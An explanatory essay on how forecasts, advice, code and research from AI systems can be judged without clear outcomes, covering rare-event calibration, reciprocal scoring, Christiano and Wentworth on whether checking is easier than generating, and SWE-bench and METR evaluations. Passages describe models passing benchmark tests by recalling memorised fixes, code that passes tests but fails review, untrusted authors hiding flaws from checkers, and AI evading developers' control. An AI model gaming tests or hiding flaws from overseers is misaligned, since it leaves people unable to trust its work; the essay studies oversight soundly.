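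### What 300 one-per-cent forecasts can show

Policymakers often care most about unlikely disasters, and even a long record provides little evidence about a forecaster's skill on these. Suppose a forecaster has given a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events. If she is calibrated, about 3 will happen. If the true rate is 3%, about 9 will, and the chance of seeing 3 or fewer is about 2%. A record of this length is therefore usually enough to reveal a threefold error in her 1% forecasts.

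A record of good forecasts can't justify trust in a claim that an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance, because the most likely result is that no such event occurs, whether the claim is right or several times too low.

| True rate | Events expected in 300 forecasts | Chance of no events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.3% | 0.9 | 41% |
| 1% | 3 | 5% |
| 3% | 9 | 0.01% |

A forecaster who says 0.1% when the truth is 0.3% would have a spotless record over 300 forecasts about two times in five. Telling those rates apart as reliably as 300 forecasts can tell 1% from 3% would take about 3,000 forecasts, and they would have to be independent. Forecasts that each of 300 banks will survive the year provide far fewer than 300 independent tests, because a financial crisis would cause many of the banks to fail at once.

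The Brier score is even less help in detecting errors about rare events. Forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 1% adds 0.009², or about 0.00008, to the expected score. The gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was about 250 times as large, so differences on ordinary questions would hide a tenfold error about rare disasters.

Small errors in annual risk also add up. If an event such as nuclear war has probability *f* each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. Over a century, that is 63.4% if the annual risk is 1% and about 9.5% if it is 0.1%. A forecaster's record would not reliably show which annual figure was right.

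### How accuracy falls with distance

Forecasts usually get worse as the event gets further away. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Skill lets people forecast usefully further ahead, but a record built on four-month questions tests them over only a small part of the time to 2050.

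Direct evidence on long-range forecasts is scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* looked at forecasting exercises from earlier decades and found it hard to learn much from them. Many forecasts were too vague to check, and few came with probabilities.

In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other forecasters for the probability that various countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last of these questions resolved in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* that specialists beat the others on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy was lower for longer-range forecasts on both topics, and it declined faster on borders, where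 specialists had no advantage at short range.

This gives some support for extrapolating from a record, because where knowledge helped over five years, it also helped over longer periods. But the researchers chose questions they thought forecasters had a reasonable chance of answering well, with outcomes that change slowly and for partly known reasons. Tetlock and colleagues also list small samples, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule among the study's faults, and describe its main value as starting a conversation about further work. The study tested people, and no AI forecaster of the present kind has existed long enough to be tested in the same way.

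Another test is whether people with better short-run records hold different views about the long run. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and subject specialists, for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, on subjects such as renewable energy and AI benchmarks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on them. The specialists had given much higher probabilities of human extinction this century, so the groups' short-run accuracy gave no reason to prefer either group's long-run view. With so few resolved questions, and none close in kind to extinction, the comparison could hardly have settled which view to trust.

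### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide forecasters with strong records into two separate teams. Each forecaster earns more the closer her answer is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and report honestly, her best guess at their median is her own best estimate of the truth.

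But careless answers can match each other too. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three answer 0, none gains by switching. The researchers exclude this outcome by assuming that everyone knows at least one forecaster always works hard, and that hard-working forecasters expect each other to reach the same answer. The second assumption is strong for contested questions, where careful people often reach different answers.

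Another difficulty is that a person gains nothing by using information the other team doesn't have. Large teams make this less likely. If each of 50 people on the other team independently has a 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

Shared bias is harder to fix. A forecaster who thinks the others are too optimistic about pandemics scores better by submitting an overly optimistic forecast herself. Karger and colleagues answer that people with strong records are well calibrated on a broad range of questions, so nobody should expect them to be biased. This assumes that accuracy on resolved questions carries over to unresolvable ones, which is what they needed to show.

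Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in two studies. In one, they randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, to ordinary scoring against outcomes or to a control group with no accuracy incentive. On questions that did resolve, the reciprocal group was as accurate as the group scored on outcomes, and both were more accurate than the control group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try. In the other study, teams of superforecasters used it to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams converged on a ranking that Karger and colleagues think holds up in hindsight. Convergence is weak evidence of accuracy, because the forecasters won prizes for converging.

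Reciprocal scoring between copies of one AI model is unlikely to be of much use, because the copies would agree even if they made no effort to find the truth, just as two chess engines built on the same network do.

### Markets that settle themselves

A prediction market normally pays out when the event resolves. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, design one that pays out without knowing the outcome. Participants give probabilities one after another, and each can see the earlier reports. After every report, the market closes with some fixed probability. It then pays nearly all participants more the closer their reports were to the final one. The researchers argue that the final report can stand in for the truth because the last forecaster has seen all the others and adds information of her own.

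"Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes" proposes paying most forecasters according to how closely their reports match the final one, and proves that honest reporting is in their interest under the conditions of its model. The proof depends on later reports being better informed, and it doesn't show how people will behave when money is at stake. If everyone expects the last forecaster to hold a popular but mistaken belief, they do best by reporting that belief.

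*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews the evidence for markets that settle on their own prices and finds it unconvincing. Researchers once ran a market on whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the experiments. The repeat experiments took far longer than planned, so the researchers paid traders according to the final prices. The market predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but the review doesn't count this as support because the traders had believed they would be paid according to the results. It also argues that a market with no outside result is a bubble, in which the price depends only on what traders think the price will be.

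### Early signs and conditional forecasts

Some questions resolve too late to be useful but have early signs that can be checked soon. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. They looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most.

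Suppose a sceptic gives a 10% chance that AI systems will evade their developers' control in some specified way by 2030, and says that this would raise her estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.12% to 0.5%. To be consistent, she must lower it to about 0.08% if the evasion doesn't happen. In 2030, people can score her 10% forecast and check whether she changes her estimate as promised. They still can't score the 0.5%, which depends on how she thinks the evasion relates to the catastrophe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest using reciprocal scoring to judge which early questions are most informative. They concede that the gains may be limited to the next one to five years, but think even that could save many lives.

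Policy choices need a different kind of conditional forecast, one for each option. For the fuel subsidy, an AI adviser might say that riots have a 10% chance if the ministry phases it out over three years and a 25% chance if it does so in one. If the ministry chooses three years and there are no riots, the adviser gets a Brier score of 0.01. An adviser that had said 10% for both schedules, and so had seen no reason to prefer either, would get the same score, because the 25% forecast behind the first adviser's advice never resolves.

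Conditional forecasts can mislead even when they are accurate. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates. Governments are more likely to impose them when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure masks save lives may still predict more deaths in places with a mandate. The researchers avoid this by asking what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same.

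Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, when it tested those available about a year before the article appeared. The experts it spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The institute plans to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see its effect. The finance ministry can't do this with a real economy, and success in a game with fixed rules may not carry over to one.

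### An accurate forecaster as a policy adviser

Governments and companies are already buying these forecasts. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the start-up Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios for how its industry might be regulated and has also worked for the British government.

AI forecasters are attractive largely because they are fast and cheap. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from the start-up FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An official could ask about fifty versions of a policy and look closely at the few that seem most promising. The stronger argument for AI forecasters is that the alternative is usually a human adviser whose predictions nobody has ever scored. A minister's senior economist, for example,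 might be far less accurate than the AI on the short-run questions that can be checked.

A probability is only one part of policy advice. Somebody must also choose the options and questions and decide who should bear the costs. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that leading AI models still struggled to write clear questions on complex topics and sometimes assumed data that didn't exist. This finding comes from a competitor's trial runs, but ForecastBench and Metaculus don't test this skill because they supply the questions. An adviser can also affect its own record. If investors learn that the ministry's system expects a currency crisis, they may sell the currency and help cause one. If several ministries consult the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once, which would be less likely with several human advisers.

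A detailed answer from an AI system can make its forecast seem better supported than it is. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the writer asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes it answered 7%. Readers can check its reasons, which included the number of different cold viruses and the cost of installing air cleaning. The system also noted that the country has no routine nationwide count of colds, so the question may never resolve. A philanthropist could reasonably use the obstacles it listed to question the managers of a project to reduce these infections, but would have little basis for treating 7% as more reliable than 3% or 15%.

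The ministry could use a forecaster in a similar way. It could ask for monthly forecasts of fuel prices, bus fares and protests under both schedules, record them before deciding, and then score the forecasts for the schedule it adopts. These scores would not show whether one year would have been better than three. But if the first year's forecasts were badly wrong, the officials would know before the second round of cuts to stop relying on the system's account of how the country responds to fuel prices.

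## Is checking an answer easier than finding one?

The ministry can score a forecast of next year's bus fares because anyone can look the fares up. For work that gives no such result, many plans for supervising AI systems rely on the claim that checking work is easier than producing it. People usually credit this claim to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, doubts that people could verify the most important proposals of a very capable AI system. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano replies that Yudkowsky is probably wrong, because in research and development verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

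He has given examples elsewhere. A mediocre researcher in theoretical computer science can recognise an important new idea that she could not have had. Engineers who can test a new chip can tell whether it works with far less effort than it took to design and make it. It is much easier for physicists to confirm that quantum mechanics explains known experiments than it would be for anyone to invent the theory. He thinks the same is true of fuzzier work, such as philosophy papers, but admits that the evidence there is less objective.

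The claim that checking is easier than finding has weaker and stronger versions. The comparative version is that checking takes less effort than finding, however much effort both take. Reviewing a proof for a month is easier than spending ten years finding it, but a month can still be too long to wait. A stronger version is that checking is easy enough for people to hand over work they cannot do and get what they wanted. The strongest is that a checker will never accept a bad answer. Jan Leike, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, calls the comparative version "a very general principle". He has described the strongest version as unlikely to be true.

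### Answers that come with a certificate

Computer scientists have an exact model of the comparative claim. A yes-or-no question belongs to a class called NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. In symbols, there is a fast checking program V such that

the answer for x is "yes" if and only if some certificate c, no longer than p(|x|), makes V(x, c) accept.

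Here |x| is the length of the question and p is a polynomial, a formula such as n² or n³. "Fast" means the running time also grows no faster than a polynomial.

For example, the number 83 is a certificate that 8,051 has a factor other than 1 and itself, because one division shows that 8,051 = 83 × 97. Someone searching for a factor by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on would need 82 attempts. The gap grows enormously as the numbers get larger. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible, and internet encryption depends on this difference.

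Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that even a proof would give Christiano's claim little support. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture doesn't address whether checking is easier than finding for other problems.

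A commenter on that post argues that checking a yes-or-no answer can never be much harder than finding it, because the checker can solve the problem herself and compare. This is right, but it doesn't help a checker who can't solve the problem. The argument also fails when a question has many good answers, since an answer that differs from hers may be just as good.

A question in NP may also have short evidence for "yes" and none for "no". In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives the example of a large body of code written by a language model. People are poor at finding all the bugs in code, but if a second model points to a possible bug, they can judge much more easily whether it is one. The bug is a certificate that the code is faulty, but there is no similar certificate that the code has no bugs, which is often what a user needs to know.

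### Why a chess move has no short certificate

Chess on the ordinary board has a fixed number of positions, so in principle one enormous table could hold every answer. To study how the difficulty grows, theorists use boards of any size, with more pieces on larger boards. According to *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018), Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that this generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete, and Robson proved the same for Go in 1983. An EXPTIME-complete problem is one of the hardest that a computer can solve in exponential time, which grows like 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem.

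Therefore, no fast method can decide who wins from every position in generalised chess. This has been proved, unlike P ≠ NP. If every winning position had a short certificate, NP would contain all of EXPTIME, which few researchers believe but nobody has ruled out. The same applies to the claim that a particular move wins, because a move wins if it leaves the opponent in a lost position.

The result depends on the rules of Go. Robson's proof uses the Japanese rules, as *Playing Games with Algorithms* explains, and relies on ko fights, in which players recapture the same point in turn. Other rules forbid repeating any earlier board position. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) places a version with such rules, in which the position comes with a compressed record of past play, in a class that researchers believe is harder still. Even deciding whether Black can kill a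 given white group, a standard exercise for learners, is PSPACE-complete. Most researchers think PSPACE contains questions without short certificates.

The claim "this move wins" is hard to check because it means that White has a good answer to every reply by Black, then to every reply after that, and so on until the win. If Black has 30 legal replies each time and the win takes 20 more moves, a full list has 30²⁰ lines, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹. Many lines reach the same positions, so an endgame table can store each position once, and a simple program can check it. But the number of positions still grows exponentially with the size of the board, so the table is far too long to be a practical certificate.

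A game can have many possible moves and still be easy. Fraenkel's example is nim, in which players take turns removing any number of objects from one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. Nim games of moderate size have more possible moves than chess, yet the winning strategy is easy. The strategy is to leave heaps whose sizes, written in binary one above another, have an even number of ones in every column. From heaps of 3, 4 and 5, taking two objects from the heap of 3 leaves 1, 4 and 5, or 001, 100 and 101. The first and last columns contain two ones and the middle column contains none, so anyone can check in seconds, without playing on, that the move wins.

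Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's theorem rules out a fast test of this kind for generalised chess. But these results concern the worst cases, and particular positions can be easy. If a move gives checkmate, or leads to it through a sequence in which the opponent has only one legal reply each time, the sequence is a short proof that the move wins. In other positions, people have to play the game out, which tests the engine more than the move. Even a loss doesn't prove the move was bad, because the engine may have made a mistake later.

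### The fridge and the air conditioner

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks his disagreement with Christiano about AI comes mostly from this question. He interprets Christiano as believing that checking is generally easy, so delegating work generally succeeds. Wentworth thinks delegation usually fails in ways nobody notices. He expects that if he picked a random object in his house, such as his keyboard, desk or water bottle, and researched it thoroughly, he would find a flaw that made his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws.

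Wentworth and Christiano have argued about single-hose portable air conditioners. These machines cool their hot parts with air from the room and blow it outdoors, so warm outside air leaks in to replace it. A buyer standing in front of one notices only the cold air. Wentworth also gives the more ordinary example of desks and chairs. People bend their necks to see a badly placed screen without thinking about it, and later have sore necks with no obvious cause.

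His fridge example goes further. Suppose he wants the fridge that is best by his own long-term values. He can't write down a test for this, so the problem is not in NP. An AI system could give him a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is best, but the proof would have to assume something about his values. A proof checker would accept the proof whether or not that assumption was right, and he doesn't understand his values well enough to judge it himself.

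One reply is that choosing a fridge is hard because the problem is hard to state, not because the answer is hard to compute. If Wentworth could write a program that scored any fridge by his values, he could run it on every model in the shop and buy the one with the highest score, and choosing would be as easy as checking. This is fair, but it doesn't weaken his objection much, because people who delegate work often can't fully state what they want.

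Some critics of Wentworth's argument, including people who know Christiano's views, reply that Christiano only ever claimed that checking is easier than finding. Someone can tell that a water bottle doesn't leak without knowing how to make one, and a buyer with a flawed fridge is still better off than if he had tried to build a fridge himself. On that reading, the fridge's flaws count against the claim only if making a better fridge would be easier than noticing them.

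I think both sides are right about fridges but still disagree about which flaws matter. Wentworth argues that people can easily delegate whatever they can check, so the properties they can't check become the main obstacle. If one essential property can't be checked, it doesn't help that the other ninety-nine are easy to check.

Checking only what is visible can even make the hidden properties worse. Suppose a shop sells ten fridges that look and perform alike, and five of them have a longer-lasting compressor that adds £60 to the price. Careful buyers who compare what they can see will choose the other five. They could avoid this by demanding a 15-year guarantee, which a manufacturer with a poor compressor can't afford to offer. The guarantee lets them check durability on the day of purchase, provided the manufacturer will still exist in 15 years. But no manufacturer can guarantee that a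 fridge suits a person's long-term values.

### A program that halts

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* describes a task where checking an answer is harder than finding one. The task is to write a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" will do, but checking whether someone else's program halts can be very hard. For example, a program might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to settle that conjecture since the eighteenth century.

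Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program eventually halts. Suppose such a program existed. A programmer could use it to build another program, D, which reads the text of any program and finds out whether that program halts when given its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if the program halts and stopping if it doesn't. When D reads its own text, it halts if and only if it doesn't halt, which is impossible. So the program we supposed can't exist.

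Commenters on the post objected that it compares two different tasks. A programmer can choose one easy example, while the checker must deal with anything that arrives. In practice the checker can refuse a program that is hard to check. A customer who asked for a program that halts and received the Goldbach program could send it back and ask for one without loops. A customer who ordered a pile of sand more than six inches tall and got one that was 6.0000001 inches could ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler.

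The checker can also ask for evidence. Making a semiprime, the product of two primes, is easy. Confirming that a large number is a semiprime is very hard given only the number, because there is no publicly known fast way to do it without factoring. If whoever made the number supplies the two primes, checking is easy. Someone checking a program can likewise demand a proof that it halts, and reject any proof too difficult to follow.

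### Sending back what nobody can check

Rejecting answers that can't be checked works well if there are many good answers and some of them are easy to check. For example, almost any program that a business needs can be written using only loops with a fixed limit, so a customer loses little by rejecting programs with other kinds of loops. Even a very strict checker can be useful. Suppose an AI system is right 1% of the time, and a checker recognises only one correct answer in 100 but never accepts a wrong one. The checker accepts one answer in 10,000, and every answer it accepts is right, which is useful if the system can easily generate many answers. A more generous checker that accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones accepts many more, but only about one in six of them is right.

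The rule also requires people to know when they have failed to check something. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the error. They didn't send the proof back because they believed they had checked it. A proof checker such as Lean would have rejected it.

Errors of this kind become more likely when the author is trying to hide them. An honest programmer can write secure software by keeping to methods she understands, but a checker who receives software from an untrusted author has to search everywhere for a weakness hidden in one place. Asking for another version doesn't help a checker who can't see that anything is wrong. Defenders of the claim that checking is easier reply that an AI system can help the checker look for weaknesses, and that anyone can confirm one it reports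 by carrying out the attack.

This is the same asymmetry as with bugs. The checker can confirm each weakness her assistant reports, and the programmer can fix it, but when the reports stop, the checker still doesn't know whether the software is secure or the assistant missed something. Cryptographers are in this position with AES, the standard encryption method. They trust it because experts have attacked it for years without breaking it, though nobody has proved it secure.

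| Question | Evidence that would settle "yes" | Evidence that would settle "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Does 8,051 have a factor other than 1 and itself? | The factor 83 | For a prime number, a short proof that it is prime |
| Does this software have a security hole? | A working attack | A proof of security, if someone can state every requirement |
| Does this program halt? | The number of steps after which it stops | Sometimes a proof, but no general method |
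| Does this chess move win? | An answer to every possible reply | A reply that holds against every continuation |
| Is this fridge the best one for me? | Nothing, unless I can state my values | A better fridge, if I recognise it |

The two sides also disagreed about how often an error stays hard to see after someone has pointed it out. One commenter had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write harmful code that looks innocent, and found the tricks easy for a layperson to recognise once he knew where they were. An opponent answered that people would seldom notice the cases that defeat them, so a lack of known examples is weak evidence. The reply was that researchers can look for such cases where the truth can be established. They can measure whether an error takes one hour or a hundred to confirm, and settle disputes about software by running the attack. That seems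 the right way to test the claim, although results from software may not carry over to subjects that have no test as clear as whether an attack works.

The same piece of work can be easy to check in one respect and hard in another. A programmer can review a colleague's feature much faster than she could have written it. But she has to know the plan for the whole product to judge whether it needed the feature, and she might have to do most of the thinking that went into the decision to make the product to judge whether the company should be making it. Checking is harder still for non-experts, because much of an expert's skill is knowing what to ask. A customer might see that a program works but not think to ask whether anyone else will be able to maintain it.

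So Christiano's conclusion holds when the checker can insist on evidence that covers everything important, and Wentworth's holds when an essential property has no such evidence. Most work includes properties of both kinds, and rejecting whatever can't be checked can mean losing good answers. A chess player who accepted only moves she could verify would play an engine's forced checkmates but reject the tablebase's unexplained king moves, and would probably draw a game she could have won.

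The finance ministry could ask its AI adviser to set out the plan in parts that people can check. Officials could then verify the arithmetic on savings and look up the earlier subsidy cuts that the adviser cites, but they couldn't verify that a three-year schedule is better than a one-year schedule. If they reject the advice for that reason, they still have to choose a schedule, and nobody can verify that choice either.

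## How can research, strategy or policy advice be judged by results?

The ministry has to choose a schedule even if no one can verify the reasoning behind it, so it may prefer to judge its AI adviser by the results. Chess developers judge every new version of a program this way, but the ministry will get only one result, from the schedule it adopts.

Officials can compare their country with ones that cut subsidies faster, but governments often do that because they have run out of money, and a financial crisis makes riots more likely anyway. The results of the ministry's own policy will also take years to appear and will depend partly on the oil price.

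People may also disagree about what counts as success. If fares rise slowly while the budget deficit widens, a bus passenger may be satisfied and a treasury official alarmed, though both accept the same statistics. The rules of chess define winning before the game starts, but even when a government publishes its targets in advance, people disagree about which targets it should have chosen.

### Four hundred comparable decisions

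Suppose an AI adviser raises the chance that a decision succeeds from 50% to 60%, which would be a valuable improvement. To detect it, someone could compare *n* decisions made with the advice and *n* made without it. The standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

√(0.5 × 0.5/*n* + 0.6 × 0.4/*n*) = 0.7/√*n*.

The gap of 0.1 equals two standard errors when *n* is 196, so the comparison needs about 200 decisions of each kind. As with the chess matches, the measured gap would still fall below the threshold about half the time with that many. Reaching the threshold four times in five takes almost 400 of each kind.

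A chess developer whose new version scores 60% against the old one needs only about 100 decisive games to get good evidence that it is stronger, partly because the two versions play each other. A government that made ten comparable decisions a year would take 40 years to make 400, and would replace the AI system advising it many times in that period.

The decisions must also be similar enough to count together. Four hundred choices of office furniture supplier might qualify, but a fuel subsidy, a pension reform and a border dispute are too different. Somebody has to choose at random which decisions get the advice. If officials consult the adviser mainly about hard cases, its success rate will look worse than it should.

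### Business advice for 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs

There are enough small firms to run such an experiment. Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran one in Kenya between May and November 2023 and report it in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They gave 322 randomly chosen entrepreneurs a business assistant built on GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, while another 318 had no access to the assistant. The entrepreneurs sent their questions over WhatsApp. One, who sold coffee on foot, asked how to politely refuse credit to customers who didn't pay their debts.

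Otis and colleagues surveyed all 640 about their revenues and profits three times before the assistant arrived and four times afterwards. Because assignment was random, the 318 without the assistant show roughly how the 322 with it would have done otherwise, a comparison the ministry lacks. After the assistant arrived, average monthly profit was 25,987 Kenyan shillings with it and 25,699 without it, a difference of about 1%. Otis and colleagues also estimated the average effect on an index of revenue and profit, adjusting for earlier performance. If the assistant made no difference, chance would produce an estimate at least that large about a third of the time.

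The trial could easily have missed a modest gain because profits varied widely between firms. Their standard deviation was about 31,000 shillings, more than the average profit. With about 320 firms in each group, the difference in average profits between the groups in a single survey would have a standard error of about 2,500 shillings. The assistant would have had to raise profits by about 19% for the gain to equal two standard errors. Using four surveys and adjusting for earlier performance lowers that threshold by an amount that depends on how steady each firm's profits are.

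The average also combined different results for weaker and stronger firms. Entrepreneurs whose firms had been performing below the median did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those above it may have gained more than 15%. The evidence for the loss is stronger. After Otis and colleagues corrected for testing several effects, the p-value was 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain.

The two groups did not seem to differ in the questions they asked or the advice they received, so the researchers attribute the gap to which suggestions people acted on. For example, they say, following generic advice to cut prices might reduce profits, while following specific advice to rent out new gaming accessories might raise them.

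The trial therefore measured the average effect of having the assistant, and can't show whether the coffee seller got good advice. It also ended within six months. An entrepreneur who took out a large loan on the assistant's advice might have looked successful in November 2023 and gone bankrupt in 2025. The result is specific to GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. A newer assistant might give fewer bad suggestions, but it would take another trial to find out whether users would choose well among its suggestions.

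### Code that passes its tests

Software should be easier to judge than business advice because anyone can run it. Programmers write automated tests that run the code and compare its output with what they expect, and AI developers use such tests to score the code their models write.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 tasks, takes real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code as it stood at the time, and must write a fix without seeing the tests. It passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the tests that used to succeed still do. These tests come from the change that originally fixed the problem, so they may fit that fix better than they fit the report.

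OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue report, so a fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered more than the report did. One report describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also check fixes for two other bugs.

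OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the tasks it did not audit. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated the benchmark's error rate at between 5% and 10%.

Models could also pass from memory. The projects and their fixes are public, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the reports word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the report didn't ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning the project version that introduced it. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight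 months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too.

Code can pass sound tests and still be rejected by a project's maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes to accept. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to three of the SWE-bench projects, 265 of which had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were longer than necessary or ignored the project's conventions.

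To measure how inconsistent the maintainers were, METR mixed in 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. With only 47 changes, the 68% has a standard error of about 7 points. If the true figure were 55%, the same model would score 62%. The size of the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions is therefore uncertain, but an error in the baseline is unlikely to explain all of it.

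METR does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which human contributors usually have. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a change in only one task. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but much of the difference probably comes from OpenAI's choice of hard tasks. Maintainers also reject many working changes for other reasons, so a correct change that failed a faulty test might fail their review too.

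Passing the tests is therefore a proxy for the real goal, which is code that a project can use and maintain. Better tests would catch more of the broken changes, but testing whether code is easy to maintain would require watching other programmers work on it for several years.

### Research that its own authors can grade

Scientists can test a research result by repeating the experiment or, for computational work, rerunning the code. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) added a stricter check by giving AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike the data it was meant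 for.

Each run had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for rented processors. The human authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference. They rejected both, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the data paper 1.

The agents had completed all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faults on the rented machines and supplied code that reproduces their results. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected technical errors to stop the agents. Rerunning the code would presumably give the same numbers, but the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments and to the conclusions. In the data study, the agent tried a few ways of detecting unusual data from the model's internal workings, found that none worked and concluded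 that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The failure of a few methods doesn't show that no signal exists.

Replication can therefore confirm a result without showing that it answers the question or that the question was worth asking. Reviewers made those judgements, and Kirgis and colleagues list reasons to treat them with caution. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The experiment covered only two questions, and some of its designers are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit. To test whether the agent software was at fault, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software, and it failed in much the same ways. The evidence gives reasonable grounds to believe the papers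 were poor, but much weaker grounds for a general conclusion about AI research, especially as models improve.

Other researchers have sent AI-written papers to ordinary peer review without telling the reviewers who wrote them. This removes bias about authorship, but the results depend heavily on luck. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, there is an 88% chance that at least one of twenty weak papers will be accepted.

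The agents could also ask AI reviewers for comments on their drafts. A reviewer program in the agents' own software never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the program can judge papers, because both papers were bad and a program that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. Testing it properly would also require good papers, and somebody would first have to establish which papers were good.

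### What did the A-Lab make?

In materials science, physical experiments seem to give clearer results. In 2023, a Berkeley group reported that its A-Lab, run by robots and AI software, had made 41 of 58 new target materials in 17 days. The targets came from a database of compounds that computer calculations predict to be stable. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients, then recorded how the resulting powder scattered X-rays. Software compared this pattern with the one expected from the predicted structure to decide whether the lab had made the target.

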